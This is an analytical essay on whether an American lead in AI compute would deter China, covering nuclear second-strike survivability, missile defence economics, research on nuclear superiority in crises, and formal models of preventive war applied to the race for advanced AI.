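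AI seems better suited to finding mobile launchers. Intelligence agencies probably collect more images and signals than their analysts can examine, and AI can search them for vehicles that look or move like launchers. If a satellite loses sight of a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, the truck could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres by the time a long-range missile arrives half an hour later. If the missile takes 10 minutes, the area is only about 140 square kilometres. An attacker with a faster missile or a more recent sighting therefore needs far fewer warheads to cover the area.

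The defender can respond cheaply by putting netting over roads, building dummy launchers and moving the real ones at night or under cloud. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND's Edward Geist gives a more general reason to doubt that AI will find everything. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) describes his two main arguments. The first is that the data may be false. An analyst needs a theory about which data to distrust, and more data of the same doubtful quality cannot supply one. The second is that combining the data may take too much computation. If each of 30 vehicles could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a billion possible combinations, and with 60 vehicles there are about a billion billion.

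Well-designed programs don't check every combination, so the size of these numbers doesn't prove that the problem can't be solved. Lin adds that Geist's mathematical result applies to the worst case. Real situations may be easier, and approximate answers often take much less computing. An approximate answer would greatly help a commander hunting tanks, but it is worth less to one who has to destroy every launcher. The defender will also try to make the worst case happen.

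AI can help the defender hide its forces. Geist expects "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that make deception more effective, and Lin considers the defender better placed to use AI for deception. The defender knows its own forces and can test its decoys against its own sensors, whereas the attacker must guess what the decoys look like. Because of this advantage, an American lead in compute would not automatically reveal where China's launchers are, though hiding them could still fail.

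### Disabling command systems

An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten a second strike, and the hardest to assess. AI has been improving quickly at hacking, but the company network that OpenAI's models broke into for AISI had no active defenders, and nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world. The United States has more than 150 nuclear command systems, from warning satellites to airborne command posts, and states can isolate the most important parts from outside networks or run them without computers.

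Even a successful cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation. The attacker would still have to find and destroy the missiles before the defender repaired its communications. Preparing the attack would also be risky, because a government that discovered intruders in its nuclear command system might think a first strike was about to begin.

Some states have prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if it detected signs that the leadership had been killed. These arrangements make attacking the command system less attractive but increase the harm a false alarm could do. According to Horowitz (2026), the United States, China, Britain and France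 have all said they won't integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons.

### Missile defence

Missile defence must detect a launch, track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them, all within half an hour. Winter-Levy puts the cost of a proposed American system at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and thinks it might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an attack by an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could help predict trajectories and recognise decoys, but developers would have to train it on data about enemy decoys, which the enemy can fake during its own missile tests.

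A mediocre missile defence is more useful to a state that strikes first. Suppose that a first strike destroys each of a rival's 100 warheads with probability 0.95, and that the defence stops 80 per cent of the rest. Against a full attack by all 100 warheads, the defence would let through about 20. After the first strike, it would face only about five. Each of the original warheads would have a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed on the ground or in flight, so the chance that none lands would be 37 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent without the defence. This is why a state may feel threatened by a rival's missile defence that couldn't stop its whole arsenal.

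Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the main obstacle to a disarming strike is cost, and that a large AI lead could remove it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, one side can always build more missiles than the other can afford to intercept. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering and paperwork in arms production, making weapons about ten times cheaper for the leader alone. The leader could then afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

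The argument's strength depends on how far costs would fall. Pimpale estimates this from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Making and launching rockets accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of their spending, and research and administration make up the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to get about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect savings there, since much of the price of components pays for design and testing, and defence contractors spend more than commercial firms on documents and staff with security clearances.

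A tenfold fall in cost would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The leader would no longer be at a disadvantage on the cost of each interception, but decoys could still make defence more expensive than attack. In Pimpale's example of a reversal, an interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold fall. More powerful AI might achieve this, particularly if it could also run factories. Current systems can't, but that isn't a reason to rule it out.

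A rival could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon and Winter-Levy both suggest that states facing a near-perfect defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country or send underwater drones towards its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defence. Fearon admits that one can always imagine an AGI that defeats the latest countermeasure, but thinks a policy debate can't make progress if the imagined AGI has no limits.

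### Whether the defender has time to respond

Most of these arguments that deterrence will last assume that the threatened state responds in time. Winter-Levy argues that if AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt, the slower state's forces will be unusually vulnerable for a time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are much less confident that their conclusions would hold if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months.

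The danger depends partly on what the rival can see. Interceptors take years to build, and rivals can watch the work. But a state might start using software that finds launchers in its existing satellite images without its rival knowing. A rival that can't see such a breakthrough may do nothing until it is too late, or may assume the worst and respond to one that never happened. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports a warning from RAND researchers that even a modest improvement in combining data about missile locations could substantially weaken a state's sense of security.

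States can take simple precautions without knowing exactly what a rival can do, but some of these create new dangers. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes adding nuclear weapons as one way to offset better tracking, which is what state B did in the missile model. A worried state can also drive its launchers faster, or let junior officers fire if they lose contact with the capital. Each of these protects the state's ability to retaliate but makes an accident more likely. Geist's book likewise argues that AI could have a huge effect on nuclear stability even if retaliatory forces stay secure.

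Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that anyone who hopes to rule the world by winning the race to AGI faces a dilemma. If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner still can't dictate to a nuclear rival. If AGI threatens deterrence, rivals will take great risks to preserve it, which endangers everyone, whoever is ahead. The argument is persuasive if progress is slow or visible, but it might not sway a leader who expected to disarm its rivals before they could react.

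### What equal compute would deter

Computing power alone doesn't let a state threaten retaliation. A data centre can't destroy a city, and it would make a poor second-strike weapon because its location is known, it needs a large power supply and it can't be hidden at sea. A state without nuclear weapons would remain exposed to nuclear threats even if it had as many chips as its rival. North Korea has hardly any chips, but it can deter an invasion with its nuclear weapons.

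Equal compute could still deter some attacks by denial. With AI as good as its rival's, a state could look for flaws in its own networks as quickly as the rival does. Fearon thinks that if both sides are good at penetrating military systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, which slightly favours peace. Compute probably matters most where a nuclear threat is hard to believe, as in a fight over a small piece of territory. Fearon also thinks a state with much better AI targeting might disable American forces near Taiwan early in a war. A defender with similar AI would have a better chance of preventing this.

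Equality does much less to protect the second strike. In the missile model, better AI raises f, the number of enemy missiles that each missile destroys. Equal compute might give both sides the same f, but if that f is high, each can disarm the other by attacking first. Two states with very unequal compute and well-hidden submarines would be safer than two equals that could each find all of the other's weapons. Pimpale's scenario gives the weaker state a reason to narrow the gap, because if weapons became cheaper for its rival alone, it would eventually be unable to afford to hide its own. Until costs fall that far, a state worried about its nuclear deterrent would probably gain more from making its weapons harder to find than from matching its rival's data centres.

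## How a lead is supposed to deter

Matching a rival's data centres would do little for a weaker state's nuclear deterrent, but supporters of superiority argue that a lead helps the stronger state deter its rival. They expect the rival to see the lead, believe that the stronger state will turn it into usable force, expect to lose a war, and so not start one. Each step depends on a condition that even a large lead can't guarantee.

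A lead deters a rival only if the rival can see it. A state can advertise a bomb by testing it, but hacking ability is harder to demonstrate. If the leader proves that it can break into a rival's command network, the rival will look for the flaw and repair it, but a flaw the leader keeps secret deters nobody. Public tests such as AISI's partly solve this problem because they demonstrate a commercial model's general hacking skill without revealing which networks are vulnerable.

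The rival also has to believe that the leader can and will use its advantage. Chips and models are of little use in a war until an armed force has adapted them, and the leader must care enough about the dispute to fight. Better AI could make the leader more willing to fight if it meant fewer casualties.

An attacker with limited aims may attack even if it expects to lose. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 without hoping to defeat it outright, because holding a strip of the Sinai would be enough to restart diplomacy. A lead deters such an attack only if it also puts the attacker's limited aim at risk.

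Finally, the rival has to believe that the leader won't punish its restraint. In the earlier example, better defences deterred the attacker by making an attack worth 0, against 25 for the status quo. Now suppose the attacker thinks there is an even chance that, if it holds back, the leader will make demands that reduce the attacker's payoff to −35. Holding back is then worth 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × (−35) = −5, so attacking looks better even though it will probably fail. The leader could respond by widening its lead, but that might make the demands seem more likely.

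### The evidence from nuclear crises

Nuclear weapons provide the best-studied test of superiority, because researchers can count warheads and list the crises between nuclear-armed states. Arms Control Wonk (2018) quotes the political scientist Matthew Kroenig's view that American nuclear superiority adds to strategic stability and parity does not. Kroenig accepts that states are reluctant to attack a rival that can retaliate, but he argues that superiority still helps in a crisis because the better-armed state would suffer less in a nuclear war and so can run a higher risk of one.

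In the example of Fearon's auction, the stronger state would accept only a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war, while the weaker state's ruler would accept 20 per cent. If superiority halved the stronger state's expected losses, that state would accept 4 per cent. For it to accept 20 per cent, superiority would have to cut those losses by nine-tenths.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested the theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. The data set has 52 entries because it counts each participant once for each nuclear opponent it faced in a crisis. States with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to win, even after Kroenig controlled for conventional forces and for the kinds of states that get into nuclear crises. *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) reports that superior states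 achieved their basic goals 53 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for inferior states. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, the statistical chapter of the 2018 book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, Kroenig estimates that superior states are more than ten times as likely to succeed. The raw success rates differ by a factor of about 3.5, so the larger estimate presumably reflects the statistical adjustments.

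The political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that the superior side had won only 10 of the 20 crises, no better than chance. The comparison with chance is misleading because the crises often had no winner. The table below summarises their own list of outcomes. Its last column leaves out five American-Soviet crises, such as the one over Angola in 1975, that Charles Glaser considers too minor for nuclear weapons to have affected.

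| Outcome | All 20 crises | Without Glaser's five |
|---|---|---|
| A side with nuclear superiority won | 10 | 8 |
| Only the weaker side won | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody won | 8 | 6 |

Kroenig's pattern is probably not luck. If a coin toss had decided each of the 12 crises with a winner, the superior side would have won at least 10 of them only about 2 per cent of the time. But the United States was among the winners in seven of the superior side's ten wins, so the pattern could reflect some other American advantage, and 20 crises are too few to separate the possible causes with much confidence.

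The result also depends on how researchers code the cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that it lost statistical significance when they credited each state with its allies' weapons. Kroenig called that coding unreasonable, since the United States forced its allies Britain and France to back down over Suez in 1956. Kroenig thought removing states protected by a nuclear ally would be a better check, and the result held when they were removed.

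### Deterring and compelling

A better objection, from Sechser and Fuhrmann, is that many of Kroenig's victories are successes for deterrence. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, China held military exercises to discourage moves towards independence, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier and other ships. Kroenig counts the result as an American victory, presumably because China didn't attack. Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt that American nuclear superiority contributed, but even if it did, it helped preserve the status quo and didn't force a concession from Beijing.

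Their own study covered more than 200 compellent threats. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and states without nuclear weapons more than 30 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to what the attacker would suffer by carrying out the threat. A nuclear attack to gain territory would provoke an enormous backlash, and a state seeking territory has already been surviving without it. They list American threats that failed despite overwhelming superiority, including those against Panama in 1989 and Serbia in 1999.

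Kroenig suspects that something is wrong with their data, because the data also imply that conventionally weaker states make more successful threats, which would be strange. This could happen if strong states have to make explicit threats mainly to stubborn opponents, because others give way without one. The figures would then understate how much strength helps.

The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann study compellent threats, and mostly compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't. Kroenig studies crises that mix compellence with deterrence, and compares larger arsenals with smaller ones. He defends the mixture on the grounds that the two are hard to separate in practice. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was practising deterrence if the status quo was the situation before Soviet missiles arrived, and compellence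 if it was the situation after.

This is a fair point about Cuba, but the distinction is still useful. Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* that the whole case for superiority rests on confusing deterrence with the power to extract concessions, because the weapons and resolve that prevent an attack can't simply be reused to extract concessions. This criticism matters less to a government that only wants to avoid being attacked. That government needs to know whether superiority deters attacks.

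Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, tested this more directly by looking at who starts crises. If superiority deters, states should start fewer crises against nuclear rivals with larger arsenals. Suh found no such reduction, and the result held under several measures of the nuclear balance. There are too few cases to rule out an effect, but the study that comes closest to testing whether a lead deters does not support the claim.

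The Kargil conflict of 1999 shows how a crisis can count as a win for the side with nuclear superiority even though deterrence failed. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir although India probably had material for more nuclear warheads, and India drove them out. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Kroenig's book, the deterrence specialist Negeen Pegahi argues that the Pakistani generals who planned the operation had hardly been thinking about nuclear weapons. India also forbade its forces to cross the Line of Control that divides Kashmir, though its supposed advantage should have made it bolder.

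A state with nuclear superiority may get its way before a crisis begins. Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, found that superiority was associated with victory in crises when the two arsenals were similar in size but gave no advantage when they were very unequal. Sukin argues that a much weaker state gives in before a crisis starts, unless giving in would also threaten its existence. The lopsided crises that do happen therefore involve weak states with so much to lose that they will accept a high risk of nuclear war. A large lead could thus settle many minor disputes without a crisis but fail in the most dangerous ones.

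Glaser doubts that extra warheads matter once both sides can destroy each other. A hundred nuclear explosions on American cities and ports might cause society to collapse, so another hundred would add little. Kroenig's measures of damage, such as the number of people killed, do not capture this. Glaser adds that the serious American-Soviet crises came before both sides could clearly destroy each other, so they cannot be used to test whether superiority matters after that point. This argument fits Berlin and Cuba better than the crises of 1973 and 1979, which are also on Kroenig's list.

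Kroenig answers that very few pairs of nuclear states have ever been in that position, and Glaser agrees that superiority can help against an opponent with only a few weapons. They also disagree about what American policy shows. Kroenig asks why the United States has kept thousands of warheads if a few dozen on submarines would be enough, and suggests it needs the extra resolve to protect more than thirty allies. The size of the arsenal shows American leaders valued superiority, but they could have been wrong about its effect on their rivals.

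### Equality, hierarchy and war

International relations theorists have debated the same question about conventional power. *The Balance of Power and War* explains that balance-of-power theory starts from the absence of a world government, which leaves every state to protect itself. If one state becomes much stronger than the rest, nobody can stop it from imposing its will, so the theory predicts that rough equality keeps the peace. Power transition theory predicts the opposite. A dominant state sets the rules, and weaker states can't challenge it even if they dislike the rules. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches equality with the dominant state.

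Researchers test these theories by comparing pairs of states, usually measuring power with an index of population, industry and armed forces. *Gravitating toward War* reports that unequal pairs appear less likely to fight, which favours power transition theory. But powerful states get into more conflicts than weak ones, because they have more means and reasons to fight. If two states each have 10 units of power and one grows to 20, the pair becomes more unequal, which seems to reduce the risk of fighting, but also more powerful, which seems to increase it. So the finding about unequal pairs doesn't show that one state can make a pair safer by building up alone.

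The size of the advantage may matter too. Research on neighbouring Asian states in the 1950s and 1960s suggested that only overwhelming superiority, around ten to one, substantially reduced the risk of war. The United States leads China by about seven to one in AI compute, but its lead in overall power is much smaller. China has about four times as many people and manufactures more goods. If power transition theory is right, the two countries are already close enough in power to face a higher risk of war, and a lead in compute would reduce that risk only if it produced a much wider military or economic lead.

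Power transition theorists also say that a challenger needs a motive. *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* argues that near-equality gives a challenger the opportunity for war, and dissatisfaction with the status quo makes it willing to fight. This is a problem for a strategy of staying ahead by holding a rival back, because American chip controls, for example, may reduce China's opportunity to fight but also give it another grievance.

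The statistical question may also be badly posed. Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, criticizes researchers for mixing ordinary balances of power with nuclear "balances of terror" and overlooking geography and alliances. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) finds that there is still no consensus on whether equality or superiority is more likely to trigger armed disputes, and that research has neglected how a state's power weakens as it operates further from home. Taiwan is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast and about 10,000 from the American mainland, so a large overall American lead could be rough equality, or a disadvantage, around Taiwan, where the two countries are most likely to fight.

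### Computing against Soviet numbers

The United States has relied on computing before to deter an opponent that looked stronger. In the 1950s it used nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger army, a policy that strategists later called the first offset. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear weapons and still had many more tanks in Europe. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, and William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, chose to exploit the American lead in electronics instead of matching the number of Soviet tanks, an approach that became the second offset.

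They planned to find Soviet reinforcements far behind the front with airborne radar, use computers to turn the radar data into targets, and destroy the columns with guided weapons before they could join the battle. An experimental programme called Assault Breaker tested the combination. It never entered service as a single system, but the United States later built radar aircraft, precise long-range missiles, stealth bombers and satellite navigation. This was deterrence by denial, since the weapons would make an invasion fail without a nuclear attack on Soviet cities.

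Soviet officers saw the American lead and believed that it would become usable military force. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, argued publicly that accurate long-range conventional weapons were becoming nearly as effective as nuclear ones. Soviet military writers were already expecting a revolution in warfare before the Americans had fielded much of the technology. Ogarkov wanted Moscow to invest in the same technologies, so the lead also encouraged competition.

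It is much harder to show that the second offset prevented a war. The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe in the 1980s, but it hadn't done so in the previous three decades either, and both sides had nuclear weapons throughout. We would need evidence that Soviet leaders had seriously considered attacking and that the new weapons changed their minds. Soviet fears of an American first strike in 1983 suggest that the assurance side of deterrence was weak.

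Iraq refused to leave Kuwait when the United States threatened war, and Sechser and Fuhrmann count this among the American threats that failed. Saddam Hussein had not yet seen what the new weapons could do, or did not believe it. The weapons worked very well against Iraq in the 1991 war that followed. A technological lead may therefore help win a war without deterring it if the other side doesn't recognize the lead until the fighting starts.

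Current proposals for another offset put more weight on speed. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the American think tank the Special Competitive Studies Project, argues that the decisive advantage is now how fast an armed force can adapt its software and tactics. This advantage would be hard to copy because it depends on how an organisation works. It would also be hard for a rival to see before a war, so it would be less useful for deterrence than for fighting.

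### The argument for an American lead in AI

*Promethean Rivalry*, a 2025 CNAS report by Drexel, now at the Hudson Institute, applies the case for superiority to AI. Drexel expects little meaningful cooperation between Washington and Beijing, and concludes that even near-equal capabilities would be hazardous because the two would probably race to the bottom on norms for autonomous weapons, surveillance, genetic engineering and catastrophic risks. Drexel therefore recommends decisive technical superiority over China, with a larger American lead in compute, data, talent and institutions. To people who fear that racing will make AI less safe, Drexel replies that the race has already begun and no better alternative is feasible.

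This is mainly an argument about who sets the rules, and it could be right even if superiority deterred no attacks. It also depends on China behaving better, or mattering less, when it is further behind. Drexel thinks China's weak safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI. An American lead would not by itself make Chinese developers more careful, and might tempt them to cut more corners to catch up. It could still reduce the danger if other countries used American systems instead of Chinese ones, which is what Drexel favours.

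Drexel also notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived and gave way to a decades-long stalemate, which is a reason for caution about how long superiority lasts. The report recommends continued diplomacy on military AI and on AI in nuclear command, which might provide some of the assurance that a lead does not.

China's government objects to the goal itself. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations on military AI, it urged countries, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage, and warned that doing so could cause miscalculation and damage trust. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI. China has an interest in saying this because it is behind, and its 2017 plan aims to make it the world's main centre of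 AI innovation by 2030. But if Chinese leaders believe even part of it, they see the American lead as a way to hold China back, and would be hard to convince that restraint will leave them safe.

### A lead that followers can copy

A lead in AI models is a doubtful deterrent. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, and Lawfare argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors because AI knowledge leaks easily.

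Suppose the United States develops a model three months before China, and each country's armed forces need 12 months to field it. The United States then has the new capability to itself for three months, and a Chinese government that wants to attack can wait until that period ends. If China needs only six months to field its version, it will have the capability three months before the United States, despite having developed it later.

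The leader may have a newer model by the time the follower catches up, so it could stay three months ahead indefinitely. How well this lead deters the follower depends on how much three months of progress helps in a war. The follower is always outmatched if each generation of AI can defeat the defences built with the previous one, but the lag hardly matters if each generation only plans supply convoys slightly better. AISI's tests suggest that the advantage can be large in hacking, but it is probably much smaller in weapons that depend on factories and training.

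The American lead in compute meets the conditions better, because it is easier to see, slower to copy and still useful when the two sides' models are equally good. But to deter China, American forces would have to turn the extra computing into better defences or more accurate attacks, and China would have to expect these to defeat its plans.

A lead that is easy to copy has the advantage of being less frightening. If the Chinese government expects to catch up within months, it has little reason to think that the United States will soon be able to dictate terms permanently. Chip controls and greater secrecy about new methods could make the American lead last longer and so strengthen the threat it poses, but they would also make it harder for Beijing to believe that waiting is safe.

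## When an expected shift in power makes attack rational

A Chinese government that expects to match each new American model within months can wait, but one that expects to fall behind for good has a reason to attack now, even if both countries would prefer peace. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a bargain fails because one side cannot guarantee that it will keep its word once it is stronger.

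Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains why states may fight even when a peaceful deal would leave both better off. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know in advance that the promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates, so the declining state may fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

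### The condition for a preventive attack

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon worked out when an expected shift in power makes attack rational. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. The declining state has a chance p1 of winning a war this year and a lower chance p2 from next year on. War lowers its payoff by c a year. It values a benefit next year at d times the same benefit now, so if d is 0.9, receiving 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today.

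The winner of a war takes the whole stake for good, so attacking now is worth p1 − c a year for ever, or (p1 − c)/(1 − d) in today's terms. If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can offer it this year is the entire stake, worth 1. From next year, the rising state will leave it only what it could get by fighting then, which is p2 − c a year. The declining state attacks when

(p1 − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d(p2 − c)/(1 − d),

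which simplifies to

p1 − d·p2 > (1 − d)(1 + c).

Fearon writes the condition using the rising state's chances of winning and counts the cost of war as a lump sum, but the two versions are equivalent.

If d = 0.9, c = 0.2 and the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 60 to 50 per cent, the left-hand side is 0.15 and the right-hand side is 0.12, so the state attacks. The table compares this case with two others.

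| Case | p1 | p2 | c | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest fall | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Large but steady gap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1 | 1 | No |
| Total collapse, with nuclear retaliation | 0.6 | 0 | 5 | −44 | 1 | No |

The simplified formula works only if p2 is at least as large as c. Otherwise the declining state would not fight next year even if it were left with none of the stake, so the rising state can take all of it. Waiting is then worth 1 this year and nothing afterwards, as in the last two rows.

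When the chance of winning isn't changing, the condition reduces to p1 > 1 + c, which no probability can satisfy. In this model, a steady gap therefore never gives the weaker state a reason for preventive attack, however large it is. A stable seven-to-one American lead in compute need not provoke China, but a much smaller lead might if Beijing expected it to turn quickly into a military advantage.

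The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the fall from 60 to 50 per cent takes two years, with five percentage points lost in each. The left-hand side is then 0.105 in the first year and 0.10 in the second, both below 0.12, so the declining state does not attack. The rising state can keep the peace by leaving its rival 85 per cent of the stake in the first year and 80 per cent in the second. If the whole fall comes in one year, even leaving its rival 100 per cent that year does not prevent an attack.

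The cost of war, c, has little effect on the decision to attack until it is high enough to rule out an attack altogether. When c is 0.2, the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 53 per cent, and doubling c to 0.4 lowers that figure only to about 51 per cent. The higher cost makes war less attractive, but it also makes waiting less attractive, because a rival that knows the state is more reluctant to fight can demand more from it later. Once c reaches 0.5, however, a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning now will not attack even if it expects to lose everything by waiting.

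Nuclear retaliation can push the cost far beyond that point. In the last row of the table, war costs five times what the stake is worth. Even a one-in-ten chance of such a war would add 0.5 to the expected cost, enough to prevent the attack. This is reassuring about an open war between the United States and China, but less so about a limited strike that a leader believes will not escalate.

Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects its rival to attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody thought that Iraq would invade the United States if it conquered Saudi Arabia, but control of so much oil would have given Iraq great leverage. A Chinese leader could likewise be sure that America would never start a war and still worry about what America would demand over Taiwan or trade once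 it had much better AI.

### How much the rising state will take

In the first row of the table, a fall of only ten points causes a war. This happens in large part because Fearon assumes that the rising state makes all the demands, and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, has the declining state make the offers instead, and measures the cost of war as the share of the stake that fighting destroys. The declining state therefore keeps all of what war would have destroyed. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the stake and d is still 0.9, a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning attacks only if it expects that chance to drop below about 28 per cent. A fall to 50 per cent no longer comes close to causing a war.

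The two models require shifts of different sizes to make attack rational because they make different assumptions about how the stronger side will use its strength. A leader that restrains its later demands can grow a good deal more powerful without provoking an attack, provided its rival believes it will show that restraint. That belief is hard to create because the leader will be free to change its mind. Fearon notes that the rising state may even gain by giving away some of its new strength. In the age of balance-of-power politics, European states that took territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' reasons to attack.

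Powell shows more generally that bargaining fails when power shifts in a single period by more than the amount peace would save. For very patient states, if war destroys 20 per cent of the stake, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points for bargaining to fail. Powell also shows that the same condition explains two other kinds of war that look quite different.

One such shift in power can lead to preemptive war. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that negotiates suddenly loses power because its opponent can strike first instead. With 20 per cent of the stake at risk, no peaceful bargain holds if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 points higher when it attacks than when it is attacked. AI that could disable an opponent's networks in the opening hours of a war might create such an advantage. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages cause wars by themselves.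 European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first in July 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

The other arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, and compute might be another. A state that agreed to give up advanced chips would have less bargaining power in the next negotiation, so it might refuse a concession that it would make if it were the last one. In the models, small concessions that change the balance gradually don't lead to war, but a small concession that produces a big jump in power can, as it might if one more large cluster were enough to reach AGI first.

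Powell also describes a motive for attack that does not depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper than paying forever. An AI race that consumed a growing share of both economies would strengthen this motive, even if neither side pulled ahead.

### Failed strikes and hidden programmes

So far, an attack has meant a full war that settles the dispute. A government worried about a rival's AI would probably consider something smaller, such as a missile strike or sabotage, which might fail. Suppose stopping the rival's programme for good would bring the attacker 50 units of benefit, and the strike and its aftermath would bring it 20 units of harm. The strike is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If a failed strike would bring another 20 units of harm, because the rival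 retaliates harder and hides what is left, the chance has to be above 57 per cent.

Destroying a data centre may also only delay the rival's programme, because researchers keep the methods they have learned and copies of the model may be stored elsewhere. If that delay is worth 15, the attacker loses by striking even if the strike is certain to hit its target. A short delay is worth much more if the attacker is about to overtake the rival, or believes that whoever reaches AGI first will stay ahead permanently.

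The attacker may not know whether there is a threat to remove. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro focus on this uncertainty in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Fearon's model treats the shift in power as something that just happens, like population growth. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to build weapons, which a rival can deter by threatening war. If everyone can see who is arming, a state that would be attacked for arming doesn't start, and there is no war.

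When a state can arm in secret, it may hope to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack on ambiguous evidence. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming. They use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their example.

Suppose that a state would lose 60 if it let a rival arm, and would lose 20 by attacking, which would certainly stop the rival. Attacking is rational if the chance that the rival is arming is above one in three. If the loss from attacking falls to 6, the threshold falls to one in ten, and nine out of ten attacks made at that threshold would hit a state that wasn't arming. Effective ways to sabotage AI programmes at little loss to the attacker could therefore lead to more mistaken attacks.

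AI fits this theory awkwardly. Outsiders can see large data centres but not what the chips inside are doing. The threat of war also probably deters AI investment less than it deters a nuclear weapons programme. A state can give up a bomb without making its citizens much poorer, but giving up data centres would do more economic harm because companies build them mainly to serve paying customers. In this respect AI is closer to the economic growth in Fearon's model, which a rival cannot deter without unreasonable sacrifice.

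Secrecy can also cause war by making the two sides disagree about who would win. Fearon describes how Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a more capable army than Russia realised. It couldn't prove this without revealing how it planned to win, so Russia refused to compromise and Japan attacked. A state with a powerful unreleased model would face the same difficulty in proving its strength.

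### Whether the leader or the follower attacks

The most detailed application of these ideas to AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the same framework and main finding.

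They identify four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in full in *Import AI 430*: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes both war and excessive demands by a rival that has grown stronger. The variables fit the formal models well. The expected shift is the gap between p1 and p2, and the expectation of excessive demands separates Fearon's hair trigger from Powell's more forgiving result.

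According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders have time to catch up and less reason to fight. In the two-year example above, spreading the fall in power over a longer period can also remove the motive for war.

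Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which preventive pressures might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is surprising because most discussions of preventive attack concern a desperate follower striking the leader.

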